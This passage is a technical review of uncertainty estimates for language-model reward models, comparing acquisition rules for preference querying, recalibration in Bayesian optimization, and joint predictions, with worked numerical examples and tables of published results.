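Acquisition by variance computes the variance of p_1 to p_M for every available pair and queries the pair with the largest value. If every head gives a pair a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0. If half of the heads give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a rule that uses only the average scores the two pairs equally.

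The difference matters because the uncertainty about a single label has two parts. Writing p̄ for the average,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The total on the left is 0.25 for both pairs. When all heads agree on 0.5, all of it is label noise. When they split between 0.9 and 0.1, noise accounts for 0.09 and disagreement for 0.16. If the two groups of heads are equally plausible at first, one label in favor of y makes the 0.9 group nine times as plausible as the other and moves the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.82. The same label leaves the average prediction at 0.5 for the pair on which all heads agree.

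The rule measures how much the heads disagree about which response is better, not how much they disagree about the reward. Suppose half of the heads score y higher by 4 and half score it higher by 8. They disagree a lot about the size of the difference, but their probabilities that y is preferred are 0.982 and 0.9997, so the variance is below 0.0001. A label for this pair would almost certainly favor y, so it would provide almost no information.

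### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found no benefit from this rule. They trained ensembles of 417-million-parameter reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They started each model from the same pretrained language model with a new random output layer, then trained all its weights on a different random half of the data. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the label of the one the acquisition rule ranked highest.

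Besides variance, they tried picking the comparison whose average prediction was closest to 50%, and a form of Thompson sampling that uses the scores of one randomly chosen ensemble member. After 4,096 labels, none of these rules gave a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection, on either Reddit posts or news articles.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. To test its epistemic uncertainty separately, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its choice probabilities as the truth and used it to label data for new ensembles. They then measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the predicted and true probabilities. The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. They conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely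 explain why active querying failed.

Even a perfect estimate would not reach a correlation of 1, because a very uncertain prediction can be close to the truth by chance. Suppose that errors are Gaussian, that half of the pairs have a true spread of 1 and half a spread of 2, and that the ensemble estimates these spreads exactly. The rank correlation between the spread and the size of the error is then 0.35. A value of 0.36 could therefore mean that the estimate was poor, or that the pairs differed little in true uncertainty, so an acquisition rule had less to gain. The correlation rose with the number of ensemble members, which suggests that noise in small ensembles was part of the problem.

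Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. If so, fine-tuning and active querying, which are both meant to save labels, work against each other. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this leaves the members little room to disagree, and active querying relies on their disagreement. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several models, or finding a way to simulate ensembles of thousands of members with little compute. They also warn that experiments with a fixed pool may understate the value of active querying, since newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the pool.

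### Small heads and new candidates

Eisenstein and colleagues later pretrained several language models from scratch, but used them for optimization, not querying. Work on querying has mostly kept a single pretrained model and varied only the small heads on top of it, such as the ten that Dwaracherla and colleagues trained. These heads all receive the same embedding, so if it omits something that matters to raters, no head can represent it.

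Dwaracherla and colleagues also replaced the fixed pool with 100 Gemini Nano responses to each prompt, from which the acquisition rule picked two for the simulated rater to compare. They updated the reward model on the rater's answers after every 32 queries. To evaluate the model, they had it choose the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and measured how often the rater would prefer its choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

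Their best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one head at random and takes the response that head rates highest, then draws more heads until one prefers a different response. These two responses form the query. With this rule, the reward model matched the result of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many labels. Double Thompson sampling also clearly beat the best rule they found for a single reward model without uncertainty. That rule mostly compared responses that already had high scores.

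Choosing queries by variance did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Both rules used the same kind of ten-head reward model, so the quality of the uncertainty estimate probably doesn't explain the gap. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that choosing by variance collects information whether or not that information helps to find the best response.

A small example shows how this can happen even if every spread is exactly right. Assume independent Gaussian rewards for four responses:

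| Response | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| C | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | −2.5 | 2.0 |

Variance-based acquisition compares responses C and D because their order is the most uncertain. But there is only about a 1% chance that either is the best, so the comparison hardly helps a system that returns the best response. Double Thompson sampling almost always compares A and B instead.

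Improved reward accuracy from averaging the ten heads is unlikely to explain most of their gain. On a common set of 40,000 queries, the ten heads predicted individual labels about as well as the single reward model did, and were much better only at predicting labels jointly.

### Online training with 100 heads

The language model in those experiments never changed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach while also training the policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, and 100 small heads predict the outcome of every possible comparison between them. The pair whose predictions vary most across the heads goes to a simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The reward model and the policy are both updated after each batch of 64 answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy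 matched one from conventional offline training on 200,000.

To keep the heads diverse, each one adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. Together, the extra networks increase the reward model's size by well under 5%.

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which differ in where the responses come from and how the pair is chosen:

| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair for the rater | Policy for new queries changes |
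|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | Never |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random 2 of 16 | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 | Every 64 labels |

The tenfold saving compares information-directed exploration with offline training, so it combines the benefits of online learning and uncertainty. The comparison between the online and information-directed algorithms comes closest to isolating the benefit of uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues report that periodic and online training were much better than offline training, and that information-directed exploration gave a further large improvement, but they do not state a separate multiple for that last step.

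Some of the online gain also depends on a small positive constant, unrelated to uncertainty, that Asghari and colleagues added to each reinforcement signal. Earlier online algorithms eventually collapsed during training, and adding the constant prevented this.

Even the comparison between the two online algorithms does not show that the variance measures what the reward model has yet to learn. The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Asking a rater about the second pair is more useful. But these examples come from the initial heads, which had not seen any labels. Those heads are random functions of the embedding, and they disagree most about pairs with very different embeddings. A rule that picked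 the two most dissimilar responses might have made the same choice. That rule would be a useful baseline, because random selection wastes labels on near-duplicates.

Acquisition by variance succeeded here but gave weak later results in the 2024 experiments, probably because the candidates changed. In 2024, the same language model generated the candidates throughout, so the rule could keep selecting poor responses for labeling. In the newer system, candidates come from a policy that improves during training, so poor responses gradually disappear from the pool and a rule that ignores quality does less harm.

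Asghari and colleagues do not report checking the calibration of either the predicted probabilities or the spread of the heads. The same simulator provides the labels and evaluates the final policies, so the experiment shows that the algorithm learns this simulator's preferences quickly. The paper's larger claim, that a million labels would match a billion offline, is an extrapolation from curves fitted to at most 200,000 labels.

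Every comparison is also equally easy for a simulated rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that queries chosen only because they are informative may be hard for people to answer. If people take longer over such pairs or answer them less reliably, using a tenth of the labels would cut costs by less than a factor of ten. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier summarization project in which labelers under time pressure apparently favored copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy. An acquisition rule that selects difficult comparisons could make such shortcuts more common.

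### One kind of estimate, five acquisition rules

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how much the acquisition rule matters. They used 20 small heads on a frozen reward model with 4 billion parameters and fed the resulting means and spreads to five rules. Each prompt had 30 candidate responses, one from each of 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A large language model judge labeled one pair per prompt.

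Three of the rules came from earlier work:

- InfoMax selects the pair with the widest interval for the preference probability.
- Double Thompson sampling selects two responses that each come out on top in a random draw of the rewards.
- MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and compares it with its most dangerous rival.

Melikidze and colleagues added two rules meant to select pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DRTS, a reversed form of double Thompson sampling, pairs the best response in one random draw with the worst in another. DeltaUCB selects the pair in which one response has the highest optimistic probability of beating the other.

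They then trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model and a policy of the same size on each set of labels. They trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. The table has a column for each of four collections of prompts. The first number in each cell is the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, a collection of comparisons. The second is the policy's average gain on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. Both gains are relative to the model before training.

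| Selection | UltraFeedback | Skywork | Combined | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 / 0.046 | 0.223 / 0.033 | 0.269 / 0.041 | 0.360 / 0.052 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 / 0.016 | 0.244 / 0.012 | 0.300 / 0.015 | 0.306 / 0.020 |
| Double Thompson | 0.224 / 0.023 | 0.219 / 0.012 | 0.247 / 0.013 | 0.243 / 0.017 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 / 0.016 | 0.184 / 0.008 | 0.219 / 0.009 | 0.264 / 0.008 |
| DRTS | 0.312 / 0.127 | 0.256 / 0.101 | 0.309 / 0.088 | 0.348 / 0.107 |
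| DeltaUCB | 0.339 / 0.120 | 0.262 / 0.095 | 0.292 / 0.105 | 0.383 / 0.114 |
| Best and worst by judge | 0.318 / 0.111 | 0.325 / 0.108 | 0.325 / 0.125 | 0.344 / 0.138 |

For policies, the three established rules did worse than random selection on every collection, while DRTS and DeltaUCB gained more than twice as much as random selection did. So the same kind of uncertainty estimate produced all of the worst results and some of the best.

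The judge's scores suggest why. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the preferred and rejected responses averaged 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5 under double Thompson sampling, compared with 4.52 and 3.56 under random selection and 4.75 and 1.97 under DRTS. Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as intended, but DPO apparently learns little from comparing two good ones. InfoMax mostly selected responses from small, older models because their quality was hard to predict, and its preferred responses averaged only 3.67.

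This also helps explain why double Thompson sampling ranked first in the 2024 experiments but below random selection here. In 2024, the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses from a single language model, so training it on comparisons among strong candidates suited that task. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of comparisons, and DPO changes the policy itself.

The reward-model results are much closer. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four collections, by 0.023 to 0.061, and DRTS and InfoMax beat it on three. But when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the table. The average policy gains in these repetitions were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the random baseline.

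Tuning may explain some of the apparent advantage of uncertainty-based selection for reward models. The search covered up to 12 ensemble settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept those with the best benchmark results, while random selection has no such settings. If all 12 settings were equally good and results varied as much as in the repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.011 to 0.025), the best result would exceed the average by about 0.02 to 0.04 by chance.

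It is also unclear whether DRTS and DeltaUCB need uncertainty at all. The method in the last row of the table uses no uncertainty estimate. It has the judge score all 30 responses, then pairs the best with the worst. For policies, it matched or beat both rules on most collections, although it needs 30 judgments per prompt instead of two. A method that needs fewer judgments would pick the best and worst responses by the reward model's mean scores. For DeltaUCB, this amounts to setting the interval multiplier β to zero. Melikidze and colleagues tried only 1 and 2, so their results don't show how much the spreads add to the means.

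The results also depend on the training method and the candidates. With SimPO, another way to train a policy on the same pairs, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS 0.181, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. With DPO, restricting the candidates to the 15 largest language models reduced DRTS's gain from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models instead, the gain was 0.090.

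### Selection without a reward ensemble

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates the candidates. They trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5.

Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Each cycle of querying and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

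Active selection most clearly helped Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random selection, the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, whereas with active selection it changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

This evidence comes from only three runs per combination, and the drop of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9. That is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. For Llama-3.2-3B on the instruction-following task, the pattern was reversed with one judge. Active selection lost 9.4 points on average, while random selection gained 1.1.

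These experiments also provide little evidence about reward uncertainty, because the active rule does not use an ensemble or any other estimate of it. The rule first selects the prompts with the highest response entropy, meaning those for which the policy's responses could vary most. A request for a poem would have high entropy even if the reward model could score every poem accurately. From the responses to these prompts, the rule then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much training has changed the probability of each response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a large difference means that the model already assigns a high probability to one response winning. This second step is closer to the search for quality gaps in DRTS than to acquisition by variance.

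Oh and colleagues show that random pairs from the current policy are a strong baseline. Asghari and colleagues used a similar baseline and still reported a large gain from choosing pairs by variance, but the two experiments differ in selection rule, policy, rater and training method.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

In all of these experiments, the benefit of a label depends on what the reward model or policy learns from it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the reward model does not learn from the labels it requests. When the reward model's uncertainty about a comparison exceeds a threshold, the system sends the comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a slow but accurate language model, and uses its answer instead of the reward model's prediction. Uncertainty is useful here if it identifies the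 comparisons on which DeepSeek-R1 is most likely to correct the reward model.

The reward model has 8 billion parameters and takes both responses as input together, so it estimates their difference in reward directly. Its uncertainty resembles the spread of a Bayesian last layer and grows as a new comparison gets farther from the training data. As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the same number of randomly chosen comparisons to the judge.

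| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain comparisons sent | Accuracy, random comparisons sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

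On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons achieved 86% of the improvement from sending all of them, while random selection achieved 36%. The judge took longer to answer uncertain comparisons, but selecting by uncertainty still reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

Part of this success may come from uncertainty varying with the type of task rather than with the difficulty of each comparison. On RM-Bench, the judge was barely better than the reward model on safety questions (92.0% against 91.2%) but far better on mathematics and code. If a third of the comparisons concerned safety, a rule that skipped those and sent a random two thirds of the others to the judge would use about 44% of the calls and achieve about two thirds of the possible improvement on each of the other types. Selecting by uncertainty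 achieved 63% of the possible improvement on chat, 66% on mathematics and 72% on code. A comparison with random selection within each type of task would show how much uncertainty contributes beyond distinguishing the types.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with this system, sending between 6% and 18% of comparisons to the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policies' win rates were 28.9% to 29.8% when the judge received uncertain comparisons, 26.5% to 28.5% when it received random ones, and 28.1% without the judge. Selecting comparisons by uncertainty also had a small advantage on AlpacaEval, but results were mixed on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. More accurate comparisons led to only slightly better policies.

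### What a querying result reveals about the estimate

If an acquisition rule beats random selection with the same candidates and training method, its scores must contain some information about which comparisons are useful, but that information may be something other than epistemic uncertainty. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, it could partly be how dissimilar the responses are, and in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, it could partly be the difference between the responses' mean scores. Both alternatives are easy to test because the embeddings and mean scores are already available.

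A failure is even harder to interpret, because a good uncertainty estimate can still lead to poor queries. In the example with four responses, acquisition by variance wastes its query although the spreads are exactly right. A good estimate could also fail to help because the candidates are similar, or because training learns little from the pairs that the rule selects. Gleave and Irving had better grounds than most for blaming the estimate, because they also measured how well it predicted errors.

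A more direct test would keep the rule, the candidates and the training method fixed and change only the uncertainty estimate. Melikidze and colleagues' software allows this, but they tested only ensembles of heads and left other estimates to future work.

Such a test could show which estimate is more useful for querying, but not whether its intervals have the right coverage. Acquisition by variance uses only the order of the variances, whereas interval-based rules also depend on how wide the intervals are. Suppose the two responses in one pair have the same mean and their spreads add up to 0.5, while in another pair the means differ by 2 and the spreads add up to 1. InfoMax selects the pair with the wider probability interval. With β = 1, the widths are 0.24 and 0.22, so it selects the first pair. With β = 2, they are 0.46 and 0.48, so it selects the second.

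Melikidze and colleagues chose β by its effect on benchmark results. DeltaUCB worked best with β = 2 for training policies and β = 1 for training reward models. Intervals of such different widths would not normally have the same coverage, so at least one would miss any given target, such as 95%.

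## Studies that measure calibration and decision quality together

Testing whether better calibration leads to better decisions requires measuring both on the same models. The most direct comparisons come from problems outside language-model training, such as minimizing a known function or controlling a simulated robot, where the true answer is easy to compute.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization searches for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, such as a neural network's accuracy as a function of its training settings. A statistical model, the surrogate, predicts the function's value at untested points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search evaluates the most promising point, updates the surrogate and repeats. The process resembles preference querying, except that each query returns a noisy value of the function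 instead of a comparison.

Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, compared four surrogates. Each one ran 1,000 searches, covering ten test problems in each of one to ten dimensions and ten random starts per problem. A search started from 10 evaluations and added 90 more. Every search selected points by expected improvement, which for a function to be maximized is

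EI = (μ − f⁺) · Φ(Z) + s · φ(Z), where Z = (μ − f⁺)/s

Here μ and s are the surrogate's mean and spread at a point, f⁺ is the best value so far, and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. EI is the average amount by which the point would exceed f⁺, counted as zero when it doesn't. The formula has no coefficient to tune, so it uses the spreads without rescaling them.

Regret is the gap between the function's true optimum and its value at the best point the search found. To measure calibration, Foldager and colleagues chose 20 levels p between 0 and 1 and, for each level, computed the share of 1,000 test values that fell below the surrogate's predicted p-quantile. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that share and p. The table gives this error for surrogates trained on 100 random points.

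| Surrogate | Average final regret | Calibration error | Correlation between the two across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.0022 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.0316 | 0.005 | −0.04 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.5614 | 0.089 | −0.23 |
| All four together | | | 0.28 |

Across all runs, worse calibration was associated with higher regret (correlation 0.28). The correlation was not significant within three of the four surrogates and was negative within the fourth, a Bayesian neural network. The overall correlation arose mostly because the Bayesian neural network had both poor calibration and high regret. It used a crude approximation that treats all the network's weights as independent, and its searches ended with more regret than picking points at random (0.30). Foldager and colleagues conclude that the choice of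 surrogate matters more than its calibration.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than one might expect from 1,000 runs. The standard deviation of the Gaussian process's regret was about 15 times its mean, so most of its searches must have ended close to the optimum, and a few failures dominate the correlation. Miscalibration was small, which left little to correlate with regret. The test values also include random noise, so the calibration error mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty, but only epistemic uncertainty is useful for choosing where to search. Calibration error measured on preference labels mixes the two in the same way.

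### Rescaling the spreads

A correlation across runs cannot show the effect of changing calibration alone, so Foldager and colleagues multiplied every spread by a constant c during the search, with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Because c is the same for every point, it changes the intervals' coverage but not their relative widths.

All four surrogates had their lowest calibration error at some c above 1, so all were somewhat overconfident initially. Yet the Gaussian process and the neural-network ensemble had their lowest regret at c = 1. Small distortions did little harm, and regret rose rapidly only when the calibration error passed about 0.08.

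That threshold is a very poor score, close to the worst calibration error that rescaling alone can cause in a model with unbiased predictions. Halving all the spreads of a perfectly calibrated Gaussian model gives an error of about 0.013, averaged over many levels. Dividing them by ten gives about 0.06, and intervals of zero width give 1/12, or about 0.083.

Doubling the spreads gives the same error as halving them, 0.013, and infinitely wide intervals also score 1/12. The calibration error therefore doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, yet at the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates generally had lower regret than underconfident ones. Foldager and colleagues explain that expected improvement behaves more like random search as the spreads grow.

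The formula shows why underestimating the spreads has a different effect from overestimating them. If the best value so far is 0, point P has a mean of −0.1 and a spread of 0.2, and point Q has a mean of −2 and a spread of 1, then EI is 0.040 for P and 0.008 for Q. If all spreads are ten times too small, P still wins, because Q's low mean makes it even less likely to exceed 0. If they are ten times too large, EI is 0.75 for P and 3.07 for Q, so the search evaluates Q. When the spreads are very large, the means have almost no effect on EI, and the search chooses the point with the largest spread.

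For reward models, these results suggest that rules that use the spreads without rescaling them, such as posterior sampling, can tolerate spreads that are wrong by a modest common factor c. In rules with a penalty coefficient, tuning the coefficient would cancel c, by the invariance argument.

The preference for overconfidence probably does not carry over to uncertainty penalties. Bayesian optimization measures the true function at every point it selects, which soon reveals any overestimate. Training a policy against a fixed reward model provides no such check, and uncertainty estimates that are too small weaken the penalty meant to keep the policy away from overrated responses. Online preference querying is closer to Bayesian optimization because the rater's answers are used to update the reward model.

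### Experiments with recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's predicted probabilities after training. If only 70% of the observed values fall below the predicted 80th percentile, the method relabels that percentile as the 70th. Foldager and colleagues applied this correction during the search, predicting each observation from all the others to measure the error in the percentiles.

Recalibration reduced the calibration error of every surrogate on the test problems, but not the regret. For the random forest, the calibration error after a search fell from 0.039 to 0.014, while average regret rose from 0.032 to 0.040. The Gaussian process's final regret hardly changed (0.0013 against 0.0012), but its total regret over the whole search rose from 6.8 to 8.9. On a second task, tuning a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, recalibration increased the Gaussian process's calibration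 error from 0.019 to 0.041.

Foldager and colleagues blame the small number of observations. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of N independent observations that fall below its p-quantile varies from sample to sample, with variance p(1 − p)/N. Averaging this variance over all levels of p gives an expected calibration error of about 1/(6N). With the ten observations at the start of a search, a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.017, as large as the Gaussian process's actual error at the end of a search. A correction fitted to so few points may well make things worse. The points a search selects are also not independent, which further reduces the effective sample size.

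Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret*, got a better result with a different correction. Theirs updates after every observation and comes with a guarantee that calibration holds in the long run for any sequence of data, even one an adversary picks. They applied it to a Gaussian process that selects points by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus a multiple of the spread. These are the lowest values found, with standard errors in brackets:

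| Test function | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 2 dimensions | 9.9 (3.5) | 8.3 (3.4) |
| Six-hump camel, 2 dimensions | −0.38 (0.15) | −1.03 (0.002) |
| Ackley, 10 dimensions | 14.6 (0.6) | 10.9 (2.3) |
| Alpine, 10 dimensions | 13.9 (1.8) | 12.2 (1.6) |

Recalibration helped on all four functions, but with five runs each, the result is clear only for the six-hump camel function, where the recalibrated search practically reached the true minimum of −1.03. The gain on the ten-dimensional Ackley function is about 1.6 times its standard error, and the gains on the other two functions are smaller than their standard errors. Foldager and colleagues also discuss Deshpande and Kuleshov's earlier recalibration method (2021), which reduced total regret in some trials and final regret in fewer.

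| | Foldager and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four | Gaussian process |
| Selection rule | Expected improvement | Lower confidence bound |
| Evaluations before the search | 10 | 3 |
| Searches per surrogate on test functions | 1,000 | 20 in the table |
| Effect of recalibration on the result | None or slightly negative | Positive, clear for one function |

The larger experiment deserves more weight, but the two do not flatly contradict each other. A search that starts from three points may begin with much worse spreads, which leaves more to correct. The selection rule also differs. With a lower confidence bound, a correction that widens the intervals acts much like a larger multiplier, so the gain may come from more exploration, which a larger multiplier could provide without recalibration. Foldager and colleagues make a similar suggestion for expected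 improvement, which has a variant with an adjustable exploration parameter.

Calibration also makes predicted losses more trustworthy, a benefit that regret does not measure. Deshpande and colleagues consider a decision maker who uses a calibrated model to predict the loss from each decision, where the loss only rises or only falls with the outcome. They prove that in the long run the actual loss is at least r times the predicted loss in no more than 1/r of cases. For example, losses of at least four times the prediction occur in at most a quarter of cases. This holds whether the decisions are good or bad, so a developer may value calibration even if recalibration never improves a policy.

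Reward models usually have thousands of preference labels, so their calibration on ordinary comparisons is much easier to estimate than a surrogate's. But developers who want to recalibrate on responses from an optimized policy face the same small-sample problem, because human ratings of those responses are scarce.

### Joint predictions

All the calibration measures so far look at one prediction at a time. But a choice between two responses depends on the difference in their rewards, and the uncertainty of that difference is not determined by the uncertainty of each reward:

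Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 · Cov(r_A, r_B)

Suppose two reward models both give response A a mean of 2.0 and response B a mean of 1.0, with a spread of 1.0 for each. The errors for A and B are independent in the first model but have a correlation of 0.9 in the second, perhaps because both responses are long and the model is mainly unsure how much raters like length. A developer wants to replace B with A only if there is at least a 95% probability that A is better.

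| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for A | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| 95% interval for B | −0.96 to 2.96 | −0.96 to 2.96 |
| Spread of the difference | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Probability that A is better | 76% | 99% |
| Decision | Keep B | Replace B with A |

The individual intervals are the same under both models, so their coverage is too, whatever the true rewards are. Posterior sampling would pick B 24% of the time under the first model and about 1% under the second. An acquisition rule based on the difference would rate this pair as much more informative under the first model.

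Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example in which looking at predictions one by one leads to a worse decision. A service recommends two of four films and wants the user to enjoy at least one. There are two equally likely types of user. One type is almost certain to enjoy the first film and dislike the second, and the other type is the reverse. The third film has a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other, and the fourth film has these chances reversed. The last two films look better individually because each has a 62% chance of pleasing a random user, compared with 50% for each of the first two. But recommending the last two leaves a 13% chance that the user enjoys neither, while recommending the first two makes it almost certain that the user enjoys one.

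Joint predictions also distinguish epistemic uncertainty from label noise. If every reward head gives the first response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, the predicted chance that two labels both favour it is 25%. If half of the heads give it 90% and half give it 10%, the predicted chance of two favourable labels is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. The average prediction for one label is 50% in both cases, so an evaluator who scores one label at a time cannot detect the difference.

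Wen and colleagues prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for good decisions. Let d be the KL divergence between the joint distribution of outcomes that ideal inference would give and the model's, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the wrong distribution then changes the expected reward of any action by at most √(d/2). At worst, the model overrates the action it picks by that much and underrates the best one by the same amount, so the loss is at most

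2 · √(d/2) = √(2d)

Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires a demanding d of less than 0.005. No such bound exists for individual predictions when the decision depends on several outcomes together, as the films show.

Evaluators can compare reward models on this kind of accuracy without knowing the true rewards, because ranking models by d is equivalent to ranking them by the probability they assign to sets of held-out labels.

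### The Neural Testbed

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested whether joint predictions matter in practice. They generated random classification problems with two input numbers and two classes. A randomly initialized neural network generated the labels, so they knew the true probabilities. They trained seven methods on between 1 and 1,000 examples at three noise levels, then measured the KL divergence of each method's predictions from the true distribution, both for one label at a time and for ten labels together.

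| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

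Calibration errors and single-label losses are nearly the same across methods, and a single network without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty does as well as an ordinary ensemble on both. The joint losses differ considerably. Adding a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each ensemble member cut the joint loss from 1.356 to 1.015, although the resulting ensemble had the highest calibration error of all. Asghari and colleagues later built their reward heads this way.

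Osband and colleagues tested decisions with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward only for that action. Each agent made 50,000 choices among 1,000 actions, each a list of 50 numbers, using Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Over ten random initializations, regret was highly correlated with the joint loss but not significantly with the loss for one label. The experiment left out Langevin sampling because it needs too much computation. The joint losses and the regrets also ranked the methods consistently when the label-generating networks had other sizes and activation functions.

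The lack of correlation between individual predictions and decision quality may have a simpler explanation. Osband and colleagues tuned every method for a mixture of both losses, and the six methods in the bandit experiment ended up with individual losses between 0.128 and 0.130. Such small differences cannot explain much of the variation in decision quality. The experiment shows that methods with equally good individual predictions can differ greatly in decision quality, but it doesn't show that poor individual predictions would be harmless.

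Some researchers doubt that joint scores add much. Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang, Sun and Grosse, which found that individual scores almost entirely determine joint ones in practice. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in how related the test inputs are. When each input has only two numbers, ten random points often lie close enough together for one label to be informative about another. Ten random comparisons from a large preference dataset may be almost unrelated, so that their joint probability is close to the product of the individual ones. An evaluator of reward models would probably have to group related comparisons, such as several about the same prompt.

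The results apply most directly to preference querying by posterior sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues found a similar pattern there. Ten heads beat a single reward model at joint prediction and querying, but not at predicting single labels. A penalty computed separately for each response uses only the spread of that response's reward estimates, so it cannot benefit from better covariances. AdvPO could benefit from them because its penalty applies to a difference between average embeddings.

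### Penalties in offline control

Offline reinforcement learning is closer to reward-model optimization than either of these problems, because the policy can exploit the learned simulator's mistakes and gets no correction during training. Lu and colleagues measured both how well six uncertainty penalties correlated with the simulator's true errors and the returns of policies trained with those penalties. They used Bayesian optimization to choose the type of penalty, its coefficient, the number of models and the length of the simulated runs separately for each of 12 tasks with simulated walking and running robots.

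The algorithm chose the standard deviation or variance of the ensemble as the penalty in nine tasks. These penalties also had the highest rank correlations with the error, at about 0.8 on data from unfamiliar policies. The algorithm never chose two penalties with much weaker correlations (0.13 and 0.03 on the simulated running robot). At this coarse level, the intrinsic test and the returns agree on which penalties are better.

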